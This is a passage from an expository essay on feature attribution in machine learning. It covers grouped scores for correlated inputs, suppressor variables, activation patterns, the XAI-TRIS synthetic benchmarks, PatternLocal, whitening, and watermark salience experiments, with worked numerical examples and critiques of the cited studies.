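The other remedy is to give correlated inputs a single score. The argument for this rests on the sampling error of regression coefficients. For two inputs with variance 1 and correlation rho, the variance of the estimated sum of their coefficients is proportional to 2 / (1 + rho), and the variance of the estimated difference is proportional to 2 / (1 - rho). Both variances also depend, in the same way, on the noise and the number of cases.

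| rho | Variance of the sum | Variance of the difference | Ratio of standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 40 | 6.2 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 200 | 14.1 |

As the correlation rises, the data determine the sum of the two coefficients slightly better and their difference much worse. At a correlation of 0.95, with 100 cases and a noise variance of 1, the standard error is 0.10 for the sum and 0.63 for the difference. If both true coefficients are 0.5, a new sample could easily give estimates of 0.8 and 0.2, or the reverse, but their sum would stay close to 1.

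The ratio of the two variances, (1 + rho) / (1 - rho), is also the ratio of the learning speeds under gradient descent. A group score therefore helps both when data is limited and when training stops too early. In the earlier example, the model that stopped early had weights of 0.35 and 0.64 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. Shuffling each column separately gives scores of 0.25 and 0.82 for that model and 1.28 and 0.08 for the best one. Shuffling both columns together gives 1.92 for the model that stopped early and 1.97 for the best one.

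An analyst can calculate a group score by removing the whole group at once, or by adding its members' signed scores for each case. Adding absolute scores can exaggerate a group's importance. For two exact copies of an input with weights of 10 and -9.4, the absolute scores add up to 19.4 times the input's size, but the copies together contribute only 0.6 times its size. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting a total for each correlated group, but their scores are averages of absolute values, so their totals could be exaggerated in the same way.

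Choosing the groups is harder. Caraker and colleagues suggest grouping inputs whose correlation is above 0.5 in absolute value. That threshold is low, because at a correlation of 0.5 the difference is only 1.7 times as uncertain as the sum (see the table). It can also put unrelated inputs in the same group because both are correlated with a third. If inputs A and B have a correlation of 0.6, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as -0.28.

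A threshold on pairwise correlation can also miss strong dependence. An input that is the sum of ten independent inputs with equal variances has a correlation of only 0.32 with each, even though the ten determine it completely. Predicting each input from all the others would reveal this, and a flexible model would also detect nonlinear relationships. This shows which inputs are redundant, but someone still has to decide how to group them.

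Knowledge of the subject is often the best guide to grouping inputs, especially when several columns measure the same thing, as perimeter and area both measure size. Defining the groups before looking at the scores is safer, because an analyst who has seen the scores can keep merging inputs until the ranking looks stable. A single group containing every input would have a perfectly stable rank but give no information about which inputs matter. After choosing the groups, the analyst should retrain the network several times and check the flip rates between groups.

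Grouping correlated features too readily discards information. In the Bach ratings, a single score for attack rate and mode would hide the finding that mode adds more than attack rate. In the Lending Club data, even a correlation of 0.86 did not justify merging age and credit history, because all the evidence indicated that their order was stable.

A group score can also hide opposing effects. In the earlier example with coefficients of 1 and -0.8 and a correlation of 0.8, the two inputs together explain a variance of only 0.36 because their effects largely cancel. The group would look fairly unimportant, even though an unusual combination of the two values could produce an extreme prediction.

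A group score's most serious drawback is that it doesn't show which member of the group the deployed model uses. Suppose postcode and income are strongly correlated, and a regulator wants to know whether a lender's model relies on postcode as a stand-in for race. Caraker and colleagues call such an audit a coin toss when the two inputs are about equally important, since retraining could reverse their ranking. This criticism is fair if the audit draws conclusions about the lender's training method. But a model that mainly uses income and one that mainly uses postcode can have the same group score and still treat an applicant with a high income and a poor postcode differently. To find out which model the lender has, the regulator must vary the two inputs separately in the deployed model, preferably in combinations that real applicants have.

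## Testing attributions on data with known answers

Retraining can't reveal an error that every run repeats, such as the 80:20 split between two columns, which came only from the columns' units. To catch such errors, researchers need data for which they know the right scores. Those scores are rarely known for real data, so researchers generate synthetic data. They decide which inputs carry information about the target, train a model, and check whether an attribution method credits those inputs and no others.

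### An uninformative input with a large weight

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use a problem small enough to solve by hand. The target z is 1 or -1 with equal probability, and there are two inputs:

x₁ = z + η₁

x₂ = η₂

The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. Only input 1 contains the target. Input 2 is a suppressor, independent of the target but useful for removing noise from input 1.

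The best guess of η₁ from x₂ is c(s₁/s₂)x₂. Subtracting this guess from input 1 gives

x₁ - c(s₁/s₂)x₂ = z + remaining noise

The remaining noise has variance s₁²(1 - c²) and is independent of x₂, so input 2 can't reduce it further. The optimal weights are therefore proportional to (1, -c s₁/s₂).

With s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the ratio s₁/s₂ is 1.265 and the weights are proportional to (1, -1.012). The uninformative input therefore gets a slightly larger weight, in absolute value, than the informative one. This weight is useful because subtracting the uninformative input cuts the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288 and raises the share of correctly classified cases from 87 to 97 percent.

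But raw weights depend on the units of the inputs. In another of Wilming and colleagues' examples, the uninformative input has more than twice the weight of the informative one. If we first rescale both inputs to a variance of 1, the ratio of the weights equals the correlation between the inputs, which is 0.53 in the example above and cannot exceed 1. Rescaling therefore stops the suppressor from ranking first in this problem, but the suppressor still gets substantial credit.

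The table gives several scores for a linear model fitted by least squares to the original inputs.

| Score | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, which is also the gradient | 0.776 | -0.786 |
| Ordinary permutation | 2.17 | 0.62 |
| Unique part (LOCO) | 0.776 | 0.221 |
| Shapley value of explained variance | 0.666 | 0.110 |
| Explained variance alone | 0.556 | 0 |

Only the last row gives input 2 a score of zero. SHAP with marginal removal and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also give it credit, because both multiply its value by its weight. (The published formula for integrated gradients contains squared inputs, which can't be right for a linear model, but the conclusion is the same.) With conditional removal, input 2 gets no credit if it enters first and some if it enters last, so its average credit is usually not zero.

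Wilming and colleagues list the Shapley value of R² among the methods that assign no importance to the suppressor. This is true only if it is computed with a shortcut that keeps the weights of the two-input model when an input is dropped. Refitting the model instead gives the suppressor, input 2, a value of 0.110 (see table).

A commonality table would show a unique part of 0.776 for input 1, a unique part of 0.221 for input 2 and a shared part of -0.221. Input 2 explains nothing alone, because its unique part and the shared part sum to zero, but its positive unique part means that the model predicts better with it.

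### Activation patterns

A linear model's weights describe how it extracts a signal from the inputs. In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed instead interpreting the model through its activation pattern, which describes how each input varies with the extracted signal. In its simplest form, the pattern is the covariance between each input and the model's output.

For an output of x₁ - c(s₁/s₂)x₂, the covariance with input 2 is

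c s₁s₂ - c(s₁/s₂)s₂² = 0

The output's covariance with input 1 is 1 + s₁²(1 - c²), which is 1.288 here. Dividing by the output's variance, also 1.288, gives the pattern (1, 0). These are the coefficients of z in the two equations that generated the data.

The result is less surprising given that a least-squares model's errors are uncorrelated with every input. Each input therefore has the same covariance with the model's output as with the target. We could calculate that covariance without fitting the model, so the model's activation pattern describes the data.

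The activation pattern avoids crediting suppressors, but like other scores that describe the data, it credits inputs that are merely correlated with a useful one. In the earlier example with coefficients of 1 and 0 and a correlation of 0.8, the pattern is (1, 0.8), so the unused input gets a high score.

### Shapes on a noisy background

Networks for images have thousands of inputs and can learn functions that no linear model can. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a set of test problems for them. Each image has 64 by 64 pixels and contains one or two tetrominoes, shapes made of four squares, on a noisy background. There are four problems:

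- In the linear problem, a T near the top left marks one class and an L near the bottom right marks the other.
- The multiplicative problem uses the same positions, but the shapes scale the background noise instead of being added to it.
- In the rigid problem, the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR problem, every image contains both shapes. They are both bright or both dark in one class, and one is bright and the other dark in the other class.

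The background is independent noise, smoothed noise in which neighbouring pixels are correlated, or a photograph. Smoothing turns background pixels into suppressors, because a network can use them to estimate the noise on top of a shape. Each dataset has 40,000 images. Clark and colleagues made the shapes visible enough for the networks to classify at least 80 percent of the test images correctly.

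They tested 16 attribution methods on up to three kinds of network. One of their measures is the share of an image's total credit that falls on the pixels of the shapes. No method was best in every case, and smoothing the background usually lowered the scores. On smoothed backgrounds in the rigid and XOR problems, nearly every method did worse than a Laplace filter, a simple edge-detection formula that doesn't use the network.

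Suppressors may not explain the whole drop on smoothed backgrounds. The drop was clearest in the rigid problem, where the shapes had a weight of 0.575 in the images with independent noise but only 0.375 in those with smoothed noise. The fainter shapes could also have lowered the scores.

In the XOR problem, a pixel in either shape is bright as often as it is dark in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the target, just as neither coin was in the earlier example. If a pixel had to be associated with the target to count as important, crediting any pixel would be wrong. Clark and colleagues avoid this problem by also accepting pixels linked to the target "by construction", which here means the pixels of both shapes.

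### PatternLocal

Activation patterns need a linear model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends them to networks with a method called PatternLocal. Like LIME, PatternLocal first approximates the network near one case with a linear function. It then measures how each input varies with that function's output across real cases, giving the most weight to nearby ones.

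Their worked example has two hidden signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d, all independent and normally distributed. The target is the sign of s₁s₂, and the inputs are

x₁ = s₁ + d

x₂ = s₂ - d

x₃ = d

The best classifier uses input 3 to cancel the disturbance and classifies by the sign of (x₁ - x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The slopes of this product with respect to the three inputs are s₂, s₁ and s₁ - s₂. When s₁ = 2 and s₂ = -1, the slopes are -1, 2 and 3, so the gradient ranks the suppressor, input 3, first. PatternLocal gives scores proportional to -1, 2 and 0.

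The proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, although the method gives more weight to nearby cases. This approximation is good only if the neighbourhood is wide. Suppose all three hidden quantities have a variance of 1, and the weights follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The scores are then proportional to -0.25, 0.75 and 0.5. The suppressor gets less credit than the gradient gives it, but still two thirds as much as input 2. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the scores approach the original slopes.

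On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other attribution methods in the XOR and rigid problems. But in the rigid problem with smoothed noise, it was no better than the edge filters and sometimes worse. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings in 200 trials, using validation images with known answers. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and several competitors had none. Real images have no known answers to tune on, so PatternLocal's advantage might be smaller in practice.

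Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on brain scans with artificial lesions added. Over the whole image, PatternLocal assigned about 3 percent of its credit to the lesions, while integrated gradients assigned 11 percent. The researchers suspect that many small scores across the rest of the image caused this result, and they consider it more realistic to evaluate only the most important regions. But their conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods doesn't hold for the whole-image measure.

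### Whitening the inputs

If correlated inputs cause the trouble, removing the correlation before training might help. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes inputs uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) applied five such transformations, one of them only loosely a form of whitening, to smaller XAI-TRIS images of 8 by 8 pixels with smoothed backgrounds. They then trained new networks on the transformed images and tested 16 attribution methods.

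Three closely related transformations that change all the pixels symmetrically worked best. They raised the average score across methods and problems nearly to the level for independent noise, though the improvement varied greatly between methods. The other two, Cholesky whitening and partial regression, helped less.

In the two-input problem the order was reversed. Partial regression, which replaces each input with the part that the other inputs can't predict linearly, was the only transformation that reduced the suppressor's weight to zero. This follows from the equations above, because the new input 1, x₁ - c(s₁/s₂)x₂, is already the optimal classifier and the model needs no other input.

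But the transformation only moves the suppressor's contribution into the new input 1. The new input 2 also contains some of the old input 1, and with the earlier numbers its correlation with the target is -0.47, even though its weight is zero. The original input 2 had a large weight but carried no information about the target. An attribution for the new inputs therefore can't be read as one for the old inputs.

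Cholesky whitening processes the inputs in order, removing from each one what the earlier inputs predict. Clark and colleagues put the informative input first, which leaves the suppressor with a nonzero weight. If the suppressor came first, it would keep its meaning and get a weight of zero. But to choose that order, the analyst would have to know already which input was the suppressor, so the order of entry is again a problem.

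### Is credit to a suppressor an error?

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) call for methods with the "statistical association property", meaning that they score an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. By this standard, crediting a suppressor is a false positive.

Their argument is based on how people use attributions. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. A researcher who sees a high score for age may look for a nonexistent link between age and the disease. A doctor who knows there is no link may distrust a sound model. Changing a suppressor can also change the prediction without changing the actual outcome, which matters when people use attributions to choose a treatment.

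The reply is that the model does use age, and an explanation of the model should show this. If a clerk records the wrong age, the prediction changes. In the two-input problem, a developer who trusted the activation pattern and stopped collecting input 2, the suppressor, would see the error rate rise from 3 to 13 percent after refitting. Janzing and colleagues' case for marginal removal supports this view, since they treat the model's inputs as numbers that someone could change one at a time.

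*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* requires that an input get a nonzero score if changing it alone from its baseline value changes the prediction. In the two-input problem, changing only x₂ changes the output, so the suppressor x₂ must get a nonzero score under this rule. The statistical association property requires that score to be zero, so no score can satisfy both.

Haufe and colleagues question whether such a model "uses" the suppressor at all. In their simplest example, x₁ = y - x₂, and the model adds the two inputs to recover y exactly. Its output is independent of x₂, because a change in x₂ in the world causes an opposite change in x₁. But if someone alters only the recorded value of x₂, the output changes by the same amount.

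The distinction matters when an input is a protected attribute such as sex. A hiring model might use sex because it predicts the target, or to remove its influence from another input. Haufe and colleagues point out that a high score doesn't show which is the case. Comparing how much the attribute explains by itself with its unique part would help. However, an input that matters only through an interaction, like each coin in the earlier example, can produce the same pattern as a suppressor.

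Wilming and colleagues define the correct answer to the two-input problem by each input's association with the target, which is a property of the data. In XAI-TRIS and the artificial lesion tests, the correct pixels are also known before anyone trains a network. An edge filter can therefore score well on these image tests even though it contains no information about the network. A method would lose points for accurately reporting that a network used background pixels to remove noise. XAI-TRIS makes one allowance for the network, which is that its measure of credit on the shapes doesn't penalize a method for highlighting only some of their pixels.

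### Watermarks in photographs

Testing the question about the model requires networks that are known to differ in how they use an input. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs, and varied how many had a translucent watermark. In the first condition, 80 percent of the dog photographs and 20 percent of the cat photographs had the watermark. In the balanced condition, half of each did, and in the last condition, none did.

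The table shows how well the networks performed on each kind of test data. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Watermarks in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: balanced | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the first row had learned to use the watermark, since their performance fell sharply when it stopped indicating the class. The networks in the second row did about equally well on all three kinds of data. An attribution method that describes the network should therefore give the watermark more credit in the first row than in the second.

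Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including integrated gradients, and divided the average credit per pixel in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. The ratio was about 2 when the test image had a watermark and about 1 when it didn't, whatever the network had learned. Across all three training conditions, whether the test image had a watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variance in this ratio. Whether the training watermarks were mostly on dogs or balanced explained only 2 to 3 percent. The ratio was highest for networks that had never seen a watermark during training.

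They conclude that salience, or how much a structure stands out in the image, influences the scores more than information about the class does. To find out what kind of salience matters, they reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high values instead of bright ones, and retrained the networks. The images looked the same, but for two of the methods the watermark now lowered the credit in its area. The same happened with integrated gradients in two of the three training conditions. For the remaining two methods, the watermark still raised the credit.

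The formula for integrated gradients may explain this. With the usual baseline of zero, any pixel coded as zero gets no credit, however much the network depends on it. These are the black pixels under the normal coding and the white pixels under the reversed coding. Some of the effect of brightness therefore comes from the baseline.

A second experiment changed the brightness of entire images in a set of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. Networks trained on data where brightness was a clue to the class scored 96.8 on similar test data but only 64.3 on test data where brightness was no longer a clue. Yet in every training condition, four of the five methods assigned higher attributions to the lightness values of brighter images.

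These results are harder to dismiss than cases where a method credits a suppressor, because they count against the methods even if the aim is only to explain the network. However, they come from one kind of network and the methods' default settings, and the measure uses absolute scores. As with the groups of inputs discussed earlier, absolute scores can exaggerate the importance of a watermark whose pixels have effects that cancel. Adding the signed scores over the watermark would show whether this happened. A more direct check is to add the watermark to a test image and measure how much the network's output changes.
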